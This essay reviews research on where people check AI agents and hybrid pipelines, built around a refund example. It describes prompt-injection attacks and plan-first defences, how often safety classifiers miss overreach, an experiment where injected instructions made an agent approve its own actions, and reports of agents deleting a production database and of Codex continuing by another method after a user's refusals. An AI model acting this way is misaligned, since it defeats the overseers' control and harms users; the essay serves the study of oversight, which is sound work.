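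Most of the 18 experiments used students in laboratories, and trained professionals may respond differently. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Software guided them through procedures with varying degrees of automation. More automation didn't make them worse at handling failures, and one measure suggested it improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

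Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant malfunctioned while the software kept working, and good software might well help people deal with a faulty valve. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues still accepted that the 2014 analysis had lacked professionals in realistic settings, and that the question remained open.

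Their objection about the valve matters for AI systems because a clerk who reviews refunds has to notice when the system itself is wrong, and the nuclear experiment didn't test that. Anthropic's experiment did, but the testers weren't working on their own code or on real projects. A closer test would plant errors in work checked by professional reviewers who know their own systems, with some supervising a pipeline and others an agent on the same tasks.

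## Systems that mix fixed and model-directed steps or switch between them

Hybrid systems combine fixed pipelines with model-directed agents, and Microsoft considers them the most common kind in production. The best place for a person to check a hybrid depends on how it combines the two designs. The cracked kettle case shows the differences, especially when the kettle was a gift and the order is in the name of the customer's sister.

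### Four ways to build a hybrid refund system

The shop could use an agent for one step of a pipeline. Code passes the customer's message to an agent whose only job is to find the order. The agent can search orders and write to the customer, so it can ask for the sister's name and search again. Code then applies the refund rule and pays. The agent can't pay anyone, but it can pick a stranger's order, and the code will approve a refund for that order if it is recent and cheap enough. A clerk can check most easily just after the agent's step, when she only has to compare the order with the customer's message.

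The reverse arrangement is an agent that calls a whole pipeline as a tool. The agent talks to the customer and decides when to call a "settle refund" pipeline, which looks up the order, applies the rule and pays. The agent can't skip the rule, but it can submit the wrong order or call the pipeline for a customer who only asked a question. The clerk should check the call, because code determines everything after it. Microsoft's software lets a caller use such a pipeline without knowing that it is one. This is convenient for developers, but if an approval prompt showed only the tool's name and an order number, the clerk might not realize that her approval sends money.

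In a third kind of system, a model writes a plan and code then runs it. Before anyone opens the customer's message, the model writes a short program to extract the order number, look up the order, apply the rule and pay. The clerk can read this plan in advance, but the order number and the amount aren't filled in yet, so she needs to check again just before the payment.

Finally, the system can switch modes during the task. The pipeline handles the refund until its lookup fails, then hands the case to an agent that has both the search and payment tools. This agent keeps control until it closes the case, whereas an agent inside one step must return control to the code. The clerk can check the case at the handover and may decide to deal with the customer herself. She can check again at the payment, when she can see whose order the agent found.

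A clerk could approve every payment in any of these systems, but how much she would have to read to judge one varies. She needs the message and the order when an agent works inside a single step, but may need the agent's whole conversation with the customer after the system changes mode.

### What fixing the plan first guarantees

Plan-first designs are mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in text it reads, such as an email or a web page. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and then emailing the boss at a fixed address. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add a step or change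 the recipient, because the assistant completed the plan before opening the calendar.

A stricter version uses two models. One plans and can use tools but never reads text from outside sources. The other reads that text but has no tools, and ordinary software passes its results along without showing them to the planner. In the refund system, the model without tools would extract the order number, and code would check that the result looked like an order number. That check would block a hidden instruction, but not a valid order number belonging to someone else.

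Wrong values can do harm even without a hidden instruction. According to *SPA* (2026), a system may follow exactly the intended steps and still send a transfer to a bank account that an attacker chose. For example, a customer could give the number of a stranger's order and ask the shop to pay the refund into a new account. The shop can prevent this by having code return the money to the card used for the order.

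The refund example also shows a drawback of the guarantee. The calendar assistant can trust the user's request and only has to distrust the calendar. A refund request is untrusted text, so the model has to plan from the shop's instructions alone, without knowing that the kettle was a gift. Unless the plan includes a branch for failed lookups, the customer gets the same refusal as from the original pipeline. The model's plan is roughly the program that a programmer would have written once for all refunds. Plan-first designs are more useful when trusted requests vary, such as when a manager asks for a different report each day.

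They also need a known set of actions. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that developers have so far applied them only where there are few tools and each tool's effects are known beforehand, which isn't the case when an agent clicks through unfamiliar websites. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a looser arrangement. The agent chooses its own actions, but a separate planner, which receives only the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, lists the expected actions. The system compares each action with the list and allows for trivial differences, such as a date written as "lastweek" instead of "last_week". In the refund agent, a search under another person's name would probably not be on the list, so the shop could use this comparison to decide when to call the clerk.

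Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a more exact guarantee for plan-first systems. He compares such a system with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys outside text. The system is secure in this sense if an injection can't make it leak anything that the twin wouldn't also leak. One way to achieve this is to permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first time the system reads untrusted text. Otherwise, an injected call can run before the tool is withdrawn. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction makes only one call.

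The refund system can't withdraw its payment tool that early, because it has to pay after reading the customer's message. It could require approval instead, but Dongol shows that the form of approval matters. If the clerk approves "the next payment" for a $60 kettle, and the model obeys an instruction in the message before making the planned payment, the injected call could use her approval to send $5,000 elsewhere. The system would then block the real refund because the approval had already been used. If she approves exactly $60 to the original card, the system rejects the injected call.

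The proofs cover only information leaks. They also exclude agents that choose every call, since these have no fixed plan to compare against. This suggests that plan-first hybrids have a practical advantage over free agents, because a reviewer can check whether the hybrid departed from its plan. But following a plan doesn't guarantee a good result. In the experiment by He and colleagues, which used an older model, a third of the attempts with top-quality plans still failed.

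People may review a plan more critically than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Reviewing a plan makes more sense if the system will use it many times. Safin and Balta describe a tool that matches applicants with public funding programmes. An agent first turns each programme's written criteria into rules that code can run, and nobody approves the individual rules. Applicants check their own profiles before the code searches for matches, and they decide what to do about programmes for which their eligibility remains unclear. An applicant can correct a wrong location but probably won't notice a wrong rule, which could mislead everyone who uses the tool. If an expert charged $20 to check a rule that served 500 applicants, the check would cost four cents per applicant.

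### Who chooses the steps and who approves them

A system can switch who chooses the steps or who approves them. When the refund pipeline hands a gift order to an agent, the model starts choosing the steps, but the same clerk may still approve the payments. Turning on Claude Code's auto mode changes only the approver, and the agent chooses the steps either way.

In auto mode, fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. They also allow edits inside the project's folder, which users can review with version control, software that records each change to the files. A model called a classifier checks all other actions, including system commands and web requests. Its first check is quick and errs towards blocking, and any action that check would block gets a slower second one.

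Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier. But the classifier's input may not show where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Plan-first designs have a similar weakness, since they also control actions better than the values in them.

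When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

This trigger shouldn't often interrupt people without cause. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and at that rate a session would need about 5,000 actions to collect twenty false blocks. But the trigger counts only the actions the classifier blocks, and the classifier missed 17% in Anthropic's test on real cases of overreach. If an agent made three dangerous attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a 43% chance that at least one succeeded before a person took over. The chance is probably lower if all three are attempts at the same action, because the classifier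 is likely to treat them alike.

The user who takes over may not be a strong safeguard either, since people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They might catch more if three blocks had already made them suspicious, but the experiment didn't test this.

Changing the approver can also change which actions get reviewed. Some users have given standing approval to broad types of command, such as any Python program. Claude Code suspends these approvals in auto mode because they would let commands skip the classifier. According to Anthropic, the approvals apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A user who switches modes to supervise more closely could therefore let some powerful commands run without review.

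Safin and Balta's document-classification system also changed the approver without changing who chose the steps. The system summarises each PDF, email or receipt that a public-sector organisation receives, picks the responsible department and emails the item there. In one version of the design, an expert checked the summary, the classification and a written justification before each email went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers left this checkpoint out of the production system. An item now goes to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

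Suppose the classifier gets 20 of 1,000 items wrong and has low confidence in 100 items, including 14 of the wrong ones. The expert reads only those 100 items, and 14% of them are wrong instead of 2%, which may help her stay alert. At the old checkpoint, an expert who caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would have stopped about three of the 20. With escalation, she can stop three by catching about one in five of the errors she sees. However, she can't catch the six errors that the classifier made with confidence, because she never sees them. Reading a random sample of the confident items would help the organisation estimate the number of these errors.

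Safin and Balta give no error rates, so their account doesn't show whether removing the checkpoint was safe. They decided against holding each email as a draft, partly because the recipients could notice a misdirected item. Relying on recipients is reasonable for an ordinary receipt but less adequate for a confidential letter, because the wrong department will already have read it.

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose putting human oversight in a separate piece of software that many systems can share. An agent sends this software a proposed action with the relevant context. The software determines whether a person needs to be involved, who it should be, what they can do and how to reach them. A shop could lower its approval threshold from $100 to $50 once for both its pipeline and its agent. Cheng and Cheng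 don't test the proposal. They suggest that repeated approvals may show that an action is safe to automate, but that is doubtful if reviewers also approve most dangerous actions.

### Shared planning and action guards in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets the user control both the plan and individual actions. A lead model writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Other models then carry out the plan by browsing the web, writing code and handling files. If the lead model determines that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one, which the user must also approve. The user can also pause the system and take over its browser.

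An "action guard" determines which actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Some clicks are irreversible and others aren't, so a model assesses each click to determine whether it needs approval.

The researchers tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant skills, to measure the value of human help. Other models simulated the user.

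| Who helped | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the system asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| A simulated user with extra information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback could improve results considerably. But the last column leaves out some of the help the simulated users gave, because they also commented on the plans and supplied an answer whenever the system failed to give one. The informed user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for much of the 21.6-point improvement. It also had a human-written plan for solving each task, which a real user wouldn't normally have. The tests used GPT-4o in spring 2025, so current agents would probably need less help with the same questions.

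The researchers also tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers turned off the safeguards in an experimental version, hidden instructions caused the system to give away private keys, and even to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. Requiring human approval offers no protection if the agent can give the approval itself. The safeguards included isolated software environments as well as human approval, so the test doesn't show how much human approval contributed.

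In a separate study, 12 people each spent an hour with the system and supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They often edited the plans to add their own preferences. Several wanted to approve payments, but half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. One noticed that the system was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it.

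Approving a plan also gave users less control over the system than it seemed to. The models often did more in a step than its description implied, and they could change their approach during the step without going back to the user.

### Mode confusion in cockpits and AI systems

Two of the 12 participants found it hard to return to a task and work out what the system had been doing, though four found it easy. Research on aircraft suggests that this could be a serious problem when a system changes mode. An aircraft's automation has many modes, such as one that holds an altitude and one that follows a programmed climb. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that this happens only when a person has lost track of the mode and the system responds to the same input differently depending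 on the mode.

More modes make automation more flexible, but Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that they also demand more of the person in charge. A pilot has to know how each mode works, choose the right one, and keep track of which is active and what it is doing. In the studies behind *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, pilots said they were surprised by mode changes they hadn't commanded. These changes occurred when the aircraft reached a target state or when the automation acted to protect the aircraft. Sarter and Woods (1993) collected their studies of cockpit automation in a report for NASA.

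Hybrid AI systems can change mode in similar ways. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks, which is a protective change that the user didn't request. A refund system could cause a mode error if its "approve" button paid one refund in pipeline mode but accepted a whole plan in agent mode. A clerk used to the pipeline might approve three payments, thinking she was approving one. The developer could avoid this by making every approval cover one specific payment in both modes.

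The comparison between a pilot monitoring an autopilot and a clerk overseeing a refund agent has limits. The clerk has more time, because a refund can wait while she works out what the agent is doing, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. But pilots train for a known set of modes and monitor the flight as their main job, while the clerk may be returning from other work. She also learns less from knowing the mode. An autopilot holding an altitude has a narrow task, but an agent in a single mode may ask a question, search other customers' orders or send money.

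Some evidence suggests that people lose track of the wider situation when they supervise agents. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites with manipulative designs. Supervision improved the overall results, but people tended to react to the agent's current action and often overlooked the manipulation. The study recommends an explicit handover of control instead of a simple switch. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that exceeded what users thought they had delegated, including one that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Neither paper measured whether people knew which mode a system was in, so the risk of mode confusion in AI hybrids is still an inference from aviation.

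### Three rules for setting oversight

The owner of a hybrid system could decide how much checking it needs based on its current mode, the least constrained mode it can enter, or the transition from one mode to another. The studies of AI hybrids described here measure task success, resistance to attacks and users' reactions. None compares these rules on the same system, so the arguments for them rely on reasoning and on research from other fields.

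Suppose a pipeline settles 900 of every 1,000 refunds and hands the other 100 to an agent. As in the earlier example, the pipeline wrongly pays 0.5% of refunds and the agent 2%, each error costs $400, and each review costs $1. The clerk catches 40% of errors.

| Reviews | Cost of reviews | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| The agent's refunds only | $100 | $2,280 | $2,380 |
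| All refunds | $1,000 | $1,560 | $2,560 |

Following the current-mode rule and reviewing only the agent's refunds costs the least overall, but the remaining losses may still be more than the owner accepts.

The current-mode rule can fail when one mode affects what happens in another. Suppose the agent wrongly writes "identity confirmed" on a customer's record and returns the case to the pipeline. The pipeline may then pay because of that note, and nobody checks the payment because the system is back in its fixed mode. The clerk would need to review anything the agent passes to the pipeline, as well as the payments the agent makes.

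The rule also works less well if users choose the mode themselves. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studied 73 people doing everyday data tasks with a conventional interface, a chat agent or both. Among those who had the agent, delegation varied far more between people than between tasks. If refund clerks behaved the same way, the mode and the amount of review would depend more on which clerk was working than on how risky the refund was.

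Always using the level of oversight that the least constrained mode needs avoids these problems, since the checks stay the same when the mode changes. But the clerk now has ten times as many refunds to review, and she may become less attentive. If her catch rate fell from 40% to 30%, the total cost would rise to $2,820, more than with no review.

It makes more sense to base the limits built into tools on the system's least constrained mode. A $100 cap on payments takes none of the clerk's time and works no matter how quickly the system changes mode. If the cap is added only after the agent takes over, a bad payment could go through first, much as withdrawing a tool late in Dongol leaves time for a leak.

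A check at the transition suits cases that a person can handle better than the agent. Researchers have studied when to hand over control for years in work on adjustable autonomy, which covers systems that vary how much they do alone. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe methods that weigh the quality of each side's decisions against delays and the effort of coordinating. Suppose the agent would get 10% of gift orders wrong and the clerk 4%. Giving her an order saves an average of $24, so it is worthwhile if her time and the customer's wait cost the shop $9. If she is away for a week and the delay costs $30, the shop would do better to let the agent continue. Mirsky and colleagues add that a handover achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

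If the clerk only approves the handover and leaves the case to the agent, the check may catch very little, because the agent hasn't yet made most of its mistakes. In the example, reviewing 100 handovers costs $100, and the agent's errors cost $800. If the clerk catches 40% of the errors that can be foreseen at handover, the check pays for itself only if those errors account for at least 31% of the $800. The clerk might notice a suspicious message at that point, but couldn't foresee that the agent would later choose the wrong order.

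In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks handoffs between agents. When one agent delegates a task to another, the classifier reviews the task first, because the second agent will treat its instructions as if they came from the user. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, in case hostile text has misled that agent. If the classifier finds a problem in this second review, it adds a warning but still passes on the results.

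All such checks depend on the software detecting the transition. Magentic-UI prompts the user to approve a new plan, but not when a model changes its approach within a step.

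## What interviews, surveys and code inspection show about how systems are built

Companies have had to choose designs and place reviewers without waiting for such comparisons. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of these choices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or a pilot.

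Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers define the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% ran fewer than five. The two sets of figures describe different systems, and many of the workflows are only partly fixed, so the figures don't show that fixed systems get close supervision, which would weaken the view that agents need more checking.

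### Fixed outside, model-directed inside

One team's system helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but the agent works on its own within each subtask. The system is therefore a hybrid, like the refund pipeline that hands the search for an order to an agent.

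The same team has a model score its confidence in each output. Experts review the outputs with low scores, and also a random sample of those with high scores as a continuing check on the system.

Commercial products often have a similar structure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, 13 of which are business platforms. These platforms typically let customers build a workflow with agents inside its steps. This fits Microsoft's claim that hybrids are common, but the index includes only products with a minimum level of autonomy, so it can't show how many companies use plain pipelines.

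Only one of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams let its agent explore without a set structure, and that system relies heavily on software to catch its errors. The agent converts code to work with a new version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It makes and tests its changes in a sandbox that mirrors the real system, and the code leaves the sandbox only after automated checks. The team also relied on expert review while it was still building its tests.

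Other teams let an agent decide what should happen but have people carry it out. Six restricted their agents to read-only access. In one case, an agent investigates failures in a company's online services, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Similarly, the shop's agent could recommend a refund and a clerk would enter the payment. The clerk would have to do this whether code or a model had chosen the earlier steps, because the system has no payment tool.

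*From Assistance to Agency* (2026) describes a similar limit on agents that help companies test and release software. The agents write changes, and human reviewers decide whether to add them to the main code. The review found no publicly documented system that could control the release process itself without human approval. Companies have mostly fitted these agents into existing review procedures, so some of the oversight may reflect those procedures more than any judgement about the agents.

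### What the step counts measure

Pan and colleagues asked in their survey how many steps a system can run "until user input is required", but users can give input without overseeing the system. A support assistant that looks up an order, writes an answer and waits for the next question has run only a few steps, even if nobody checks the answer. The "user" could also be another program, as it was for about 8% of the deployed systems. The refund pipeline finishes after a few steps without needing any input, so its owner might reasonably answer either "four or fewer" or "no limit".

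The count also omits work people do before a run. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it and reviewed its results. A developer might spend an hour on limits and a plan, then let the agent run for hundreds of steps. That agent would seem to get very little supervision by the survey's measure.

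The study also reports that 74% of systems depend on human evaluation. This figure comes from 31 responses about how teams gain confidence in the quality of a system's output. The human methods respondents could choose included expert review and deliberate attempts to break the system, so the figure doesn't mean that a person approves the actions of three quarters of deployed agents.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report steps before intervention separately for each architecture, which would be more useful. The step counts come from the survey, which had no question about whether code or the model chose the steps, so they can't be split this way. The figure of 16 workflows out of 20 comes from the interviews. The systems with short runs could be mostly pipelines, mostly agents or an even mix.

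The appendices compare deployed systems with the full survey, which includes prototypes and research projects. Systems in the full survey tended to run more steps before needing input. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams deliberately limit autonomy for production. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't follow individual systems over time, so another possible explanation is that the prototypes with the most freedom never reach customers.

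All these figures are rough. Sixty people answered the question about steps, so even a random sample would leave the 68% uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, agent conferences and an online course rather than at random, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. They also looked for working deployments, which leaves out companies that tried an agent and gave up. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

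The data are also more than a year old. Several teams were using Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and current models can work reliably for much longer. Companies may have relaxed their limits since then.

### Which came first, the workflow or the reviewer?

The interviewed teams said they used workflows to keep their systems controllable and human experts involved. If so, they chose the architecture because they already wanted oversight. A shop might build a refund pipeline because its owner wants a clerk to check every payment, in which case the clerk's presence wouldn't show that pipelines need human checks.

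*RecSys Factory* (2026) gives an industrial example of this, an agent that helps run recommender systems (the software that decides what to show each user). At the scale of the Chinese technology company Tencent, each new line of business takes three to six person-months to set up and 40 to 80 hours of human review a month. The design lets the agent decide only at particular points, chosen partly because human time is limited. For instance, the agent can propose a change of settings, but an operator decides whether to make it.

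A model's control over the steps can also lead to earlier human involvement, as the design arguments assume. Teams studied by Pan and colleagues said they limited an agent's steps partly because its planning was unpredictable, and this brought people in sooner.

A third possibility is that something else, such as high stakes, determines both. Pan and colleagues found that systems serving outside customers had especially restricted workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps, because mistakes could lose money and trust. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) argues that models weren't yet reliable enough for long unsupervised runs. That unreliability would also give a company reason both to fix the steps and to add reviewers.

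How easily the work can be checked may also matter. The code-migration team could give its agent freedom partly because tests quickly show whether code works. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost, so it has good reason to want both a predictable process and an expert review at the end.

The resulting pattern could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 companies have high-stakes tasks and usually choose pipelines, while another 50 have low-stakes tasks and usually choose agents. A person reviews the work at 90% of the high-stakes companies and 20% of the low-stakes ones, whichever architecture they chose.

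| | Pipelines with a reviewer | Agents with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Low stakes | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All companies | 38 of 50 (76%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

A survey that ignored the stakes would show that pipelines were more than twice as likely as agents to have a reviewer. It could show this even if agents needed more checking, as long as differences in stakes had a larger effect.

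Feng and colleagues point out that autonomy is a design choice, which suggests a better test. A shop could move its refunds from a pipeline to an agent, leave the payment limit and the clerk's duties unchanged, and compare the losses before and after. Pan and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and only 39% of the teams that answered had compared their agent with any non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or staff.

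### Ten applications scored from their code

Unlike the survey, code inspection can record both the design and the human involvement of the same system. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Peter Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, on five attributes: the actions a system can take, the environment it runs in, the orchestration of its agents, how often it consults the user, and how easily people can observe it. The table compares the scores for orchestration and consultation.

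| Orchestration | Always consults the user | Consults about when to stop | Never consults the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predetermined | GraphRAG-Ollama | – | Composio |
| Flexible but bounded | – | h2oGPT | AutoGen Studio, Sibyl System, Dream Team, AutoTx |
| Unbounded | GPT-Academic | – | Letta, Langflow |

Human involvement does not simply follow from architecture in the ten applications. Composio has predetermined orchestration and never consults the user, while GPT-Academic has unbounded orchestration and always consults the user. Ten applications are too few to rule out a general tendency, but they show that a developer can combine either kind of orchestration with either extreme of human involvement.

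Applications with broader access weren't more likely to consult the user either. Seven of the applications could run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the local machine, and five of those seven never consulted the user. Judged by expected loss, these are among the systems one would most want a person to check. Their developers may have had other safeguards or accepted the risk.

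Some of the scores may reflect AutoGen's default settings more than anyone's view of the task. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept them, though Composio consistently ran code outside the isolated container that AutoGen uses by default.

Three researchers did the scoring, with an overall agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most on orchestration (0.67) and consultation (0.65), so inconsistent scoring probably doesn't explain why those two attributes diverged. The comparison with reach is weaker because agreement was 0.60 for the environment and only 0.30 for actions.

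Agreement between raters doesn't show that they measured the right thing. They scored orchestration mainly by the settings that cap the number of rounds or automatic replies, counting a cap of one as predetermined and no cap as unbounded. But a program could repeat the same fixed steps without any cap, so the score is only a rough guide to whether code or a model chooses the next step.

The consultation setting is also crude, because each application gets a single score even though it may have one agent that talks to the user and several that never do. Dream Team's score puts it among the applications that never consult anyone, yet the paper describes one of its agents as requiring a person. Composio and AutoGen Studio are platforms for building systems, so a single score can't describe everything people make with them.

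Inspecting code without running it also can't show how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation, or whether the user reads a request before approving it. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks for approval only after trying several search tools. The answer may depend on what the actions do.

### Approval steps in public code

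Larger inspections confirm that a fixed design needn't include a person. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for building automations by connecting steps on a screen. Each template contained at least one language-model component. Most of a template's design is visible as a graph, although some steps contain agents. Human approval gates were relatively uncommon.

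People can review a workflow's output even without an approval gate. One template checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts the new messages, writes replies and saves them as drafts. The workflow never pauses for approval, but the owner has to send each draft and can review it first. Templates are also examples for others to copy, so a company might add a reviewer before using one, or might never use it.

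By contrast, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found "approval and authorization controls" in most of the open-source agents they inspected. Of 157 popular projects, 148 could run commands on a computer, and 137 of those (93%) had such controls.

The two inspections didn't measure the same thing, so they don't establish that agents get more human checking than pipelines. Dai and colleagues' category includes authentication, which checks who is making a request but doesn't involve anyone reviewing the action. The systems also do different work. Many of the 157 projects write software or operate a browser, whereas the most common job in the n8n templates is generating text. Developers have more reason to add an approval prompt to an agent that can delete files than to a workflow that drafts marketing copy.

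Even a genuine approval prompt may cover only one of the ways to reach an action. In 123 of the 157 projects, Dai and colleagues identified a possible path by which an action checked in interactive use could run in another mode, such as an automatic one. They say these paths need review and haven't confirmed that any are security flaws.

### Different supervision for similar agents

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, comes close to holding architecture constant because its participants all used AI assistants, mainly coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, in which the model largely chooses its own steps. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Supervision still varied widely. Respondents could choose several answers, and 69% said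 they interrupt or redirect the agent, 52% check the result at the end, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring.

Their reasons are similar to the factors in OpenAI's and AWS's guidance. About 70% supervise more closely when the work is important or risky, and 77% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Most (82%) are more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and about a third pay less attention after an agent has performed reliably several times. The study doesn't include fixed pipelines, so it can't show that architecture is unimportant, but it does show that a label such as "agent" leaves much of the variation in oversight unexplained.

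Some of that variation does not reflect how much oversight the tasks need. One developer described having three hours to deliver a piece of work, so they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test. Forty-two percent of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

People may also overstate how carefully they check. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups did different things in different settings. Still, Salerno and colleagues relied on what people remembered and chose to report, and usage records largely avoid that problem.

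Users who refuse an agent's request can't always be sure it will comply, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging a program. After a while, the agent stopped asking and continued by another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A tally of human interventions would count each refusal as a success, even if the agent went on to do what the user had tried to prevent.

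## What usage records show about oversight in practice

Usage records capture approvals and interruptions as they happen. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use agents draws on records from Claude Code and from its public API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it sees individual tool calls that it can't reliably link into sessions.

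### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

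Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. When they approve each action, they can refuse a bad one and seldom need to interrupt, but when they let the agent run, they have to step in if it goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who interrupt more aren't necessarily watching more closely. The developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed rarely watched agents in real time and talked mostly about reviewing the output afterwards.

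Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Experience may not be the cause of either trend. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run. Tracking the same people from their first session to their 750th would help separate the two explanations.

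Claude Code also stopped on its own to consult the user. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This is a useful form of escalation if the agent asks at the right moments, but Anthropic warns that it may not.

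Independent records are less encouraging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in about 4.5%, whereas in Anthropic's data the agent asked more often than users interrupted. Users also corrected the agent or reported a failure after about 46% of turns.

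Different users, newer models or different ways of counting could explain the disagreement. Developers who publish their logs aren't typical, and these logs run to September 2026. An owner who plans to rely on an agent to ask questions should first measure how often it does.

### How Anthropic scored risk and autonomy

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy was low if the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions and high if it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single action. It then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores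 within each cluster.

| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised back doors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

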